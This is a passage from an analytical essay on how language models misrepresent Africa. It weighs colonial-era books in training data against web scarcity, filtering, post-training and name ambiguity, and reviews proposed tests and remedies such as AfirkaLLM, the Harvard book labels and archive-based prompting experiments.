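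By this standard, most of the reported errors, including the apartheid townships, the coups and Lagos as Nigeria's capital, point to recent text. The main exception is Midjourney's captions about "the Dark Continent", which researchers got by showing the system colonial-era photographs. However, few of the tests checked for old vocabulary or included open-ended questions about the precolonial past.

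Economic historians Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) describe nearly the opposite problem in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*. They argue that language models learn mostly from the text of recent decades and so project modern ideas onto the past. They had GPT-5.5 label emotions in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. It agreed with the researchers on 94% of the labels, but mostly because any given emotion is usually absent. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was only 0.69. This is some evidence that old prose does not heavily influence current models. But the English of 1650 is much harder than that of 1900, and a model can misread a period's rhetoric and still have learned its facts.

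### A web with few African pages

*AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by the University of Pretoria research group Data Science for Social Impact, reports that 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language. That is the highest share so far, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses.

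Part of the shortage comes from how text is labelled. Common Crawl's software recognises only 28 African languages, and developers use its labels to choose text, so they miss a Hausa page labelled as Arabic when they select Hausa text. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduced a test of such labelling in 109 languages. Data Science for Social Impact reports that the biggest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points lower on this test, out of 100, than tools built to recognise languages.

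The text that does get through is not very representative. *AfroScope* (2026) describes web collections in African languages as noisy and heavy in religious or translated material. A religious style in a model's Yorùbá therefore doesn't show whether the model learned it from old books, because the style could come from a mission press of 1900 or a church website of 2020.

The 0.057% figure measures language, not authorship or subject, so it leaves out everything Africans publish in English, French or Portuguese, and presumably Arabic. A count of pages about Africa, or by African authors, would bear more directly on how models describe the continent in English. For Wikipedia, *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) cites mapping studies that come closer to such a count. In them, North America and Western Europe account for a large share of the articles tied to a location,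 while much of Africa has few.

Oyemike and colleagues also surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 34% reported problems with the reliability or relevance of model outputs. This category includes both outdated and non-African points of reference, so the figure doesn't distinguish old sources from foreign ones.

If scarce online text causes the failures, models should leave information out, give generic answers and perform poorly in African languages. Scarcity should affect any place with little text online, whether or not Victorian travellers wrote about it. This can be tested easily on existing models. Explorers and missionaries wrote a great deal about the kingdom of Buganda, in what is now Uganda, and much less about many other African societies. A researcher could compare answers about Buganda with answers about a society that has about as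 much modern coverage but few old books written about it. If old books matter, the answers about Buganda should use more period vocabulary and mention European travellers more often. If scarcity is the whole explanation, the two sets of answers should be about equally thin.

### Filters that drop some kinds of English

Developers filter web pages to remove what they consider poor text. Some filters use rules about length or repetition, while others are classifiers that favour text similar to a reference such as Wikipedia. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and on the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. These texts were already rare, making up at most 0.18% of the documents in any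 of the open training collections the team examined.

The comparison behind the 13 out of 16 figure is weaker than it looks. A classifier trained on tweets chose the African American texts, and the researchers kept those it gave a probability of at least 0.8. When native speakers checked its choices in a different web collection, they found features of African American Language in only 31% of the texts scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those scored above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Filters are supposed to remove such lists, so part of the apparent bias may come from filters working properly.

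Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on text from known African American sources. Most filters were more likely to keep transcribed conversations than tweets and song lyrics, but the test included no matching text from white speakers. The researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because transcripts of ordinary speech are scarce online.

The same mechanism probably affects African writing. A filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia will tend to give lower scores to a Lagos forum in Pidgin, or a page that mixes English with Twi. The study's figures don't apply to African writing, though, because the grammar is different and because African newspapers, universities and governments publish a lot of fairly standard English. The study also includes an example of software confusing the two kinds of writing. It presents a passage containing the words "Catch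 am, catch am!" as a hip hop lyric, but the passage is in Nigerian Pidgin and seems to come from a song by Fela Kuti.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct check. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who had made each site and where, then ran ten filters on a page from each. DeepMind's filtering rules for Gopher removed 26% of the pages from Northern Europe, 29% of those from Northern Africa and 31% of those from Eastern Asia. No part of sub-Saharan Africa was among the five most filtered regions. Several other filters also removed the largest share of pages from Asia, and a country's filter scores had no significant relation to its GDP. *QuRating* (2024) likewise found only a mild preference for European websites when it selected pages by writing style.

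A three-point gap between Northern Europe and Northern Africa is far too small to explain why a model recommends no city in West, Central or East Africa. But Lucy and colleagues started with pages that software had already scored as probably English, so they could not count the mixed-language pages rejected at that stage, where a bias against African writing is most likely. Filters of this kind are likely to remove informal and local voices. They have no obvious way to add colonial vocabulary, although every African web page they remove slightly raises the relative weight of the old books.

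### Post-training and the choices of developers

Post-training is the easiest alternative cause to isolate, because researchers can compare a model before and after it while the pretraining text stays the same. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) makes this comparison for nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. In one test, models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and tried to name the secret word. Before post-training, the models got about 5% to 8% right in each variety of English. After training on example conversations, one Mistral model gained 29 percentage points on the American transcripts and 20 on the Nigerian ones.

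Ryan and colleagues conclude that post-training created the disparity, but it may only have revealed one that already existed. When a model gets only 5% right, there is little room for a gap between varieties to show.

Their evidence on opinions is better. They took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered and compared the models' answers with each country's. After post-training, the models' agreement with Americans rose relative to their agreement with Nigerians, Chinese and Jordanians, but hardly changed relative to their agreement with Germans, Brazilians or Australians. This change came after the models had been trained on old books, so the books cannot explain it, though post-training could have brought out a leaning that was already there.

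A bias in one part of training does not always reach the finished model. Ryan and colleagues tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training, on the sentence "I am from" followed by a country. It gave lower scores to African and Middle Eastern countries than to English-speaking Western ones. The chatbot trained with that reward model did not seem to acquire the same preference.

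Post-training also does not always push models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on cases where a person's wishes conflict with local custom. Llama became more likely to side with the person, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the custom.

Models that seem ignorant may sometimes be reluctant to answer. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested models on surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When models declined to answer sensitive questions, their internal probabilities tended to fit local opinion slightly better than the answers they gave freely to other sensitive questions. On a different group of questions, the models answered readily but were wrong. Of the 16 countries, the models did worst on Algeria. Old books could explain only the wrong answers, and a test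 that counts all failures together would not separate these from refusals.

Prompting experiments also suggest that models have learned more than their usual answers reflect. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), better prompts moved models' answers closer to survey data for many of the countries that survey researchers group as "African–Islamic". A model that had learned only a Victorian account of these countries would probably not improve this way.

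Chinese models have much the same Western bias as models from Western companies. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a Chinese-made model to answer a survey question as people from different countries. The model chose 7 out of 10 for nearly everyone, although the real Chinese average was 2.8. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models, including China's DeepSeek-V3.1, with six countries. Without prompts about culture, the models were generally furthest from Japan and China. Shared training text, or shared examples in post-training, would explain this better than where the companies are based.

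### Names that are also ordinary words

A model can fail on a local name even when its training text contains plenty of examples. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out names of places, dishes and people from short texts in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones. In English, it found 99% of the Arab place names and almost 100% of the Western ones. Models struggled in Arabic even with names that occur more than a million times in a large web collection.

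This is partly because many Arabic names are also everyday words. For instance, the name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" means only lasagna. Arabic is an official language across North Africa, so the finding applies directly to part of the continent. Something similar could happen in Yorùbá, where Ayọ̀ is both a personal name and the word for joy, but Naous and Xu tested only Arabic and English. Errors of this kind should mostly disappear when a user asks the same question in English, unlike errors learned from English-language colonial books.

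| Cause | Expected pattern | Comparison that would separate it from old books |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | Obsolete names, "native" vocabulary, racial science, European explorers in leading roles | Subjects with many old books against subjects with few, at equal modern coverage |
| Modern news | War, coups, famine, aid | Answers about the present against answers about 1850 |
| Scarce web text | Silence, generic answers, weak African languages | Thinly covered places outside the colonial record |
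| Filters | Loss of informal and mixed-language writing | The same training mix with and without the filter |
| Post-training | Refusals, American opinions, polite vagueness | The same model before and after post-training |
| Ambiguous names | Errors in the local language only | The same question in English |

### Training with and without the old books

No published study appears to have directly tested whether old books cause models' failures on Africa. Of the three methods that could test this, a matched ablation is the most convincing. BookPAGE and the ablation by Longpre and colleagues come close to one, but neither isolates books from before 1930.

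The main part of the test is the swap already described, which replaces the old books with recent ones. The team would also have to repeat both training runs with different random starting values to see how much models differ by chance. It would then test all the models on African subjects and on comparable subjects elsewhere, both before and after giving them the same post-training.

If the ablation replaced the old books with web pages, any difference could come from having fewer books overall rather than from removing old ones. Old text would also remain elsewhere in the training data. Wikipedia, for example, includes passages from the 1911 *Encyclopædia Britannica*. The ablation would therefore measure only the effect of the books, which could be smaller than the effect of all colonial writing.

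Rare outcomes are another difficulty. To detect a difference d between two rates that average p, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

answers from each model, for an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level. The largest Polish vintage model wrote prejudiced text in about 1% of its neutral continuations. To notice if removing old books had cut such a rate from 1% to 0.5%, the team would need about 4,800 answers per model, and people who know the communities would have to read them.

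The computing cost is more manageable. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10²¹ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would take around 4,400 hours. A well-funded university group could pay for several such runs, but not for a model the size of a commercial chatbot, where the result might be different.

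### Estimating each document's influence

Training-data attribution avoids retraining. One classical form, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on a chosen output q would change if a training document z counted slightly more:

influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained model's parameters. A negative influence score means that the document made the output more likely. A researcher would score every document, rank them by influence and count how many of the most influential date from before 1930.

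The obstacle is the number of documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) calls influence functions intractable for trillion-token training data. A project on Africa could analyze only the documents that mention a given kingdom or town, but it might miss others that influence tone more generally.

Repetition is a more awkward problem for this subject because material in Mudimbe's colonial library was copied from book to book for generations. If 300 books repeat the same story about a king, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero even if the model learned the story from them collectively. Adding up the scores of all the old books helps, but the total can still fall well short of the effect of removing them all.

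### Searching the training text

Searching for matching passages takes much less compute. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the open model OLMo 2 32B's training text in about four and a half seconds per answer.

1. It finds every longest stretch of the answer that also occurs word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the stretches made of the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
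3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches a model's output did not necessarily cause that output. A phrase can occur in an 1890 memoir and in a thousand web pages, and the model may have learned it from any of them. Their examples cover fact-checking, creative phrases and mathematics, but not cultural bias.

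The method also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method. Scanned books would probably cause similar misses even when the model copies them closely, because one misread letter breaks an exact match.

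The model itself is also a problem, because 96% of the documents in OLMo 2's main pretraining mix come from Common Crawl, according to Deas and colleagues' figures. Searching that mix could find colonial text posted online, but it would reveal little about library scans. Common Corpus or the Common Pile, which include many old books, would be better to study, along with the models trained on them.

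### The nearest existing study

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, came closest to tracing a model's output about cultures to its training text. They prompted OLMo-7B, an earlier open model, to complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality eats or wears, and collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. They then searched the model's training text for documents that mentioned both the culture and the food or garment.

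To decide whether a document was really about the culture, they compared mentions:

score = log₂(mentions of this culture / mentions of all other cultures)

A document counted if its score was at least 0 and the two terms were close enough for the model to process them together. Documents with a slightly lower score also counted if the terms were within two sentences of each other. The researchers treated an item as memorised for a culture if that culture's share of these documents was far higher than other cultures' shares.

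By this measure, the model had memorised 46% of the distinct foods it named, but these made up only about 4% of its responses. Most responses named generic items such as chicken or rice. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised foods, with a correlation of 0.67. Nigeria and Morocco were in the top five, alongside Mexico, India and Japan, so scarcity does not affect all African countries equally. Clothing was worse, with no memorised items for 65 of the 110 cultures.

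Li and colleagues did not consider the documents' dates, and their method finds associations, not causes. A researcher could still use their method and data to test the role of old books, because Dolma, the model's training collection, includes Project Gutenberg and labels each document's source. The researcher could replace food and clothing with rulers, battles and customs, then count how many of the supporting documents are old books. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traced gender bias through the same collection and found that the model amplified imbalances in the text. A small number of old books could therefore have more effect than their share of the collection suggests.

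Li and colleagues cite research showing that models forget a fact unless it recurs often enough during training, which weakens the argument from thinly documented places. A district officer's memoir might supply a quarter of all the text about a small town and still not affect what the model learns, because nothing about the town recurs often enough to be retained. The model would then describe a generic African town. Old books should matter more for subjects that they mention often and modern writers mostly neglect, so a first test should start with subjects such as the kingdoms on the main explorers' routes and the smaller colonial wars.

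## What has been tried to correct the skew

Several groups have tried to correct the skew without knowing how much of it comes from old books. Some label old text so that developers can choose what to use, and some filter it. Others add African text, or give a model better sources when someone asks it a question. Most have measured how much text they gathered or how well a model handles a language. No published test seems to show that any of these methods improves how a model describes African people.

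### Labels on the Harvard books

In August 2026 the Harvard team released an annotated version of its collection, with 217 billion tokens from 983,003 volumes. Lowry-Duda and colleagues argue that the usual cleaning programs, which developers designed for web pages, throw away material that some users need. Apart from a few things such as page numbers, they mark doubtful text instead of deleting it. Their program cuts each volume into passages of about five sentences, breaking where the subject seems to change, and labels each passage with:

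- its language, according to a detection program
- any near-copy of it elsewhere in the collection
- a predictability score in bits per byte from a small modern model, the same measure that developers of vintage models use to check their cutoffs.

None of these labels includes a date. The year of publication comes from the catalogue and applies to the whole volume. It can be misleading for reprints and long series, so a developer can select by date only roughly.

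A developer could also put the year in front of each passage during training. The model might then learn to connect a claim about the Asante with 1874 and keep it out of an answer about the present. Nobody seems to have tested this on colonial writing. The Harvard team's analyses cover text quality, quotation across languages and changes in prose over the centuries, but not bias in models.

The labels for near-copies may be the most useful ones for research on Africa, because a researcher could use them to trace some of the copying between books that Mudimbe described. About 96% of the groups of matching passages span more than one volume. But the method finds only passages that match almost word for word, so it would miss a story that a later writer retold in different words.

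At least one recent general-purpose model has already been trained on the Harvard books. According to Lowry-Duda and colleagues, the developers of K2-V2, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, used them as long documents in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Comparing the model just before and just after that stage would be an easy first check of what the books changed, although the developers will have added other text at the same time.

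### What a filter would remove

Removing offensive old books instead of labelling them risks removing the work of African writers of the period too, because they often used the same vocabulary as the colonists. In *Native Life in South Africa*, published in 1916, the Black South African journalist Sol Plaatje attacked a law that stopped Black people from buying land in most of the country. A filter that looks for colonial terms would probably flag this book for words like "native".

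Some African statements survive only inside colonial documents. *Decolonizing LLMs Through Analysis of Land Treaty Literature and History* (Wisnicki and Wahu-Mũchiri, 2024) describes a British despatch of 1885 that records interviews with three leaders in what is now Botswana. The despatch gives some idea of what the leaders thought, but British officials framed it and produced it for administrative purposes. Removing it from training data because of its colonial language would also remove this record of what the leaders said.

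Suppose a collection has 1,000 European books about Africa and 10 by Africans, and a filter based on a list of offensive words removes 60% of each. The remaining 400 and 4 are in the same proportion as before, and the model has less African writing to learn from. To improve the balance, the filter would have to keep a larger share of the African books than of the European ones, and a word list gives it no way to do so.

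There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The filter tests described earlier used modern web pages, and nobody appears to have run the same filters on early African books and counted how much text they removed.

The Harvard release includes a filter that is likely to remove some African-language text. Along with the annotated text, the team supplies a plain version that leaves out repeated passages and the most and least predictable tenths of each volume. Lowry-Duda and colleagues warn that the scoring model will rate passages as unpredictable if their language was rare in its training data. The filter would therefore probably remove a Zulu praise poem quoted in an English missionary's book but keep the missionary's comments on it. A book entirely in Zulu should lose less of its text, because the cutoffs are relative to each volume. Anyone could check this by comparing the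 two versions, and developers can avoid the problem by starting from the annotated text.

### AfirkaLLM and text in African languages

The largest recent effort to add text is AfirkaLLM, a University of Pretoria project to build open datasets and models for 40 African languages. In October 2026 the research group behind it, Data Science for Social Impact, described how it had increased the number of African-language pages in Common Crawl. The group recruited 85 people in 19 countries, who chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for the crawler. Common Crawl's next collection, in late 2025, gained 343,000 pages in African languages. Setswana pages increased by 279% and Luganda pages by 160%.

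The group then checked a shortlist of 892,000 pages and kept the 109,062 that two language detectors agreed were in an African language. It combined these with existing open collections and removed very short documents and exact duplicates, which left 16.5 million documents with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. This is about a twelfth as much text as the annotated Harvard release. Much of it was already available in collections such as FineWeb-2 and MADLAD-400, so developers who already use those collections gain fewer than 18.6 billion new tokens.

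The crawl may have done more to improve descriptions of Africa in English than these figures show. It collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. If the 343,000 pages are part of that total, nearly 99% of the pages were in other languages, presumably mostly English, French and Arabic. Pages that Africans wrote in English are directly relevant to how a chatbot describes Africa in English, but the project counts pages by language rather than by author or subject, so its figures don't show how many of these pages it collected.

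The collection is also very uneven. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of it, while 173 languages have under a million tokens each and together account for about 0.1%. The group says its experiment uses a setting that evens out the languages. This is probably temperature sampling, a common method in which a language with n tokens gets a share of the training equal to

nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α.

With α = 1, each language is sampled in proportion to its size, and a smaller α raises the share of the small languages. If one language has a billion tokens and another has a million, lowering α to 0.3 reduces the ratio between them from 1,000 to 1 to about 8 to 1. But the model then trains on each token of the smaller language about 126 times as often as on each token of the larger one. This repetition adds no new information, so if most of the million tokens are Bible translations, the extra training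 is mostly on the Bible.

The October post shows that the supply of text grew. It leaves the results of the training experiment and an account of what is still missing to a later instalment, so it does not establish that any model improved.

### Models trained on more African text

Other projects have measured models, but mostly on language skills. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* that the company Vambo AI built a model, MORENA, from scratch for 12 African languages. With 1.5 billion parameters, it beat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba about eight times its size on a language benchmark. At about 12 billion parameters, those rivals must have been small models rather than the companies' main chatbots. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) also presents an open corpus and model for South African languages.

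The Igbo test described earlier comes closer to measuring cultural knowledge. AfriqueQwen, which had extra training on African languages, scored well above Llama 3.3 when the questions were in Igbo. That training probably explains part of the gap, but the two models also differ in design and earlier training. Comparing AfriqueQwen with the model its developers started from would be a fairer test of the extra training.

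Some of the added African-language text is translated from English. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) presents models that Princeton researchers adapted to African languages, along with 200 million tokens of educational web pages that they machine-translated into Swahili. Translation is a quick way to get clean prose in a language with few good web pages. But a Swahili translation of an English page about the Berlin Conference keeps that page's choice of facts, so it could carry a Western account into Swahili.

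Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, reports further grants for work on health, farming and justice. The work is still at the planning stage, and better tools for farmers would not necessarily change how a chatbot describes the history of Buganda.

### African archives, and what One More Voice did with them

For the precolonial and colonial past, the most relevant additions would be African manuscripts, newspapers and testimony from the time, but many digitisation projects produce page images rather than text. In 2022, for instance, Google put more than 40,000 pages of manuscripts from Timbuktu online. Most are in handwritten Arabic, which ordinary OCR software can't read reliably, so a language model can learn little from them until someone transcribes them.

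The One More Voice project has published a small amount of usable text. With a grant from the American Council of Learned Societies, Wisnicki, Wahu-Mũchiri and their partners digitised land treaties from eastern and southern Africa. These include the 1904 and 1911 agreements between Britain and leaders of the Maa, a group of East African peoples that includes the Maasai. A few treaties would have little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens, but they may be more useful if a user gives them to the model along with a question.

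In February and March 2024, Wisnicki and Wahu-Mũchiri tried to steer language models towards African perspectives. For their essay on the Maa, they used this procedure with Claude 3 Opus:

1. Wahu-Mũchiri wrote an outline, and they uploaded it with a long prompt asking for an African perspective and an account of any limits in presenting one.
2. They had the model gather research and expand the outline.
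3. They asked for two or three critical works for each section, by African authors where possible.
4. They had it write the essay one section at a time.
5. They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to check that the works in the bibliography existed.

Wisnicki, who ran the experiments, judged the results "admirable" on a first reading. But the Kenyan scholar's outline for the essay already included headings on foreign extraction and Victorian views of the Maa, so the essay's perspective came partly from that outline. The procedure as described also doesn't include uploading the treaties. The essay is therefore better evidence of the effect of expert guidance than of the effect of access to the records.

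Claude failed to supply any critical work by a Maa or East African author on Victorian views of the Maa, and its output attributed this to colonial sources in its training data. A model's explanation of its own training is weak evidence, as with Gemini's statements about the Jemisin novel. But the reading list did lack such work, and a user who had not asked for African authors would not have noticed.

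In another experiment they did supply a historical record, asking ChatGPT and Claude to turn the 1885 despatch into an outline for a film by an African director. ChatGPT's version still centred much of the action on Charles Warren, the British commissioner. Claude's version followed the Tswana leader Khama, but its last act added events that are not in the despatch.

The last experiment shows how a text can sound more African without becoming more accurate. Wisnicki and Wahu-Mũchiri had a small Claude model write a timeline of Tswana history, then repeatedly told it to remove "lingering Eurocentrism". The language shifted from dated entries about chiefs to first-person passages about rain and land. One entry dated Khama's reforms as chief to 1871, a year before he first became chief, and the error remained after several rounds of revision. In the final title, Tswana life is called "Malobedu",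 which looks like the name of the Lobedu, a different people in South Africa.

They present this as a proof of concept and say they focused on method rather than accuracy. They used a few models over two months and did not publish the full prompts. They want people from the region to review the output. They also did not compare it with the response to a plain request for the same essay, which would have shown how much the elaborate prompting added. They published Wahu-Mũchiri's own essay on the Maa beside Claude's so that other historians can compare them.

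The prompting research described earlier still provides the best measured result from changing a model's input at the time of use. Better prompts moved answers closer to survey data for many "African–Islamic" countries. But those surveys cover present-day values, so a model could match them and still give a colonial account of the nineteenth century.

Chatbots that search the web might do better by finding local sources, but they seem to add these to international sources rather than rely on them. Whitehead (2026), in *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?*, found 33 AI answers about humanitarian crises that cited an organisation based in the country concerned, and 28 of them also cited a United Nations body. UN agencies collect much of the data in such crises, so citing them is reasonable. The count does not show whose account the answers followed when the sources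 disagreed.

### The case for speech

Some African developers think collecting more text is the wrong priority. In *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen*, González Senosiain (2026) reports that a speaker at a September summit in Accra argued that language technology in Ghana "is not a text problem" but a voice problem. Some of the people who could benefit most don't read, so a chatbot that types in their language is of little use to them.

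The speaker's project had 16 hours of recordings, compared with about 680,000 hours for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. At 150 words a minute, 16 hours is 144,000 words, about the length of one long book. The project releases its recordings, transcripts and translations openly so that the next team can build on them. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* lists larger efforts, including Mozilla's Common Voice and the African Next Voices project.

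Recorded speech could correct the historical skew in a way that most modern web text cannot, because people passed down much precolonial history by word of mouth. The recordings would need to include that history, however. Common Voice volunteers mostly read short sentences aloud, which helps a program recognise Hausa but does not teach it about the Hausa city-states. Interviews with elders and old radio programmes would add more history, though they are harder to transcribe.

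A voice interface also leaves the underlying model unchanged. If a system translates a spoken Twi question about the Asante into English text, sends it to an ordinary chatbot and reads the translated answer aloud, the listener hears the chatbot's usual account. There is a strong case that speech improves access, but it would improve the portrayal of Africans only if the recordings also became training text or sources for answers.

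### Consent and ownership

One objection to collecting African text and speech is that outsiders would again be taking African knowledge for their own use. Yeku's argument that colonial archives served extraction applies equally to an AI company that downloads a community's recordings. The news site Context lists copyright, privacy and a scarcity of data among the obstacles to African-language AI. It quotes a Nigerian student, Lwasinam Lenham Dilli, who could find no clean Hausa–English text online for a university project.

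Governments have begun to present data collection as a way of keeping control. Togo has asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations to build models for the country's languages. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) quotes a development forum that calls this a blueprint for asserting "cultural sovereignty". Whether it is depends on who will own the contributions and who may train on them, which Barker does not say. If Togo releases them openly, foreign companies such as Google can use them as freely as local start-ups can.

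AfirkaLLM keeps the licence of every source it collects, so later users can see what the publisher allowed. But a licence doesn't show that the people whose words are in the text agreed to their use in training a model. An elder who spoke to a radio station, for example, agreed to an interview and not to having it used to train a chatbot. The people quoted in colonial records are long dead and the copyright has usually expired, so a developer can train on the 1904 agreement without asking any Maasai.

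Strict consent rules therefore slow the collection of new African material, while an explorer's memoir from 1890 remains free for anyone to use. The best compromise may be to keep sensitive recordings out of training and let approved systems retrieve them when answering questions. A community could later withdraw a recording from such a system, which is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.
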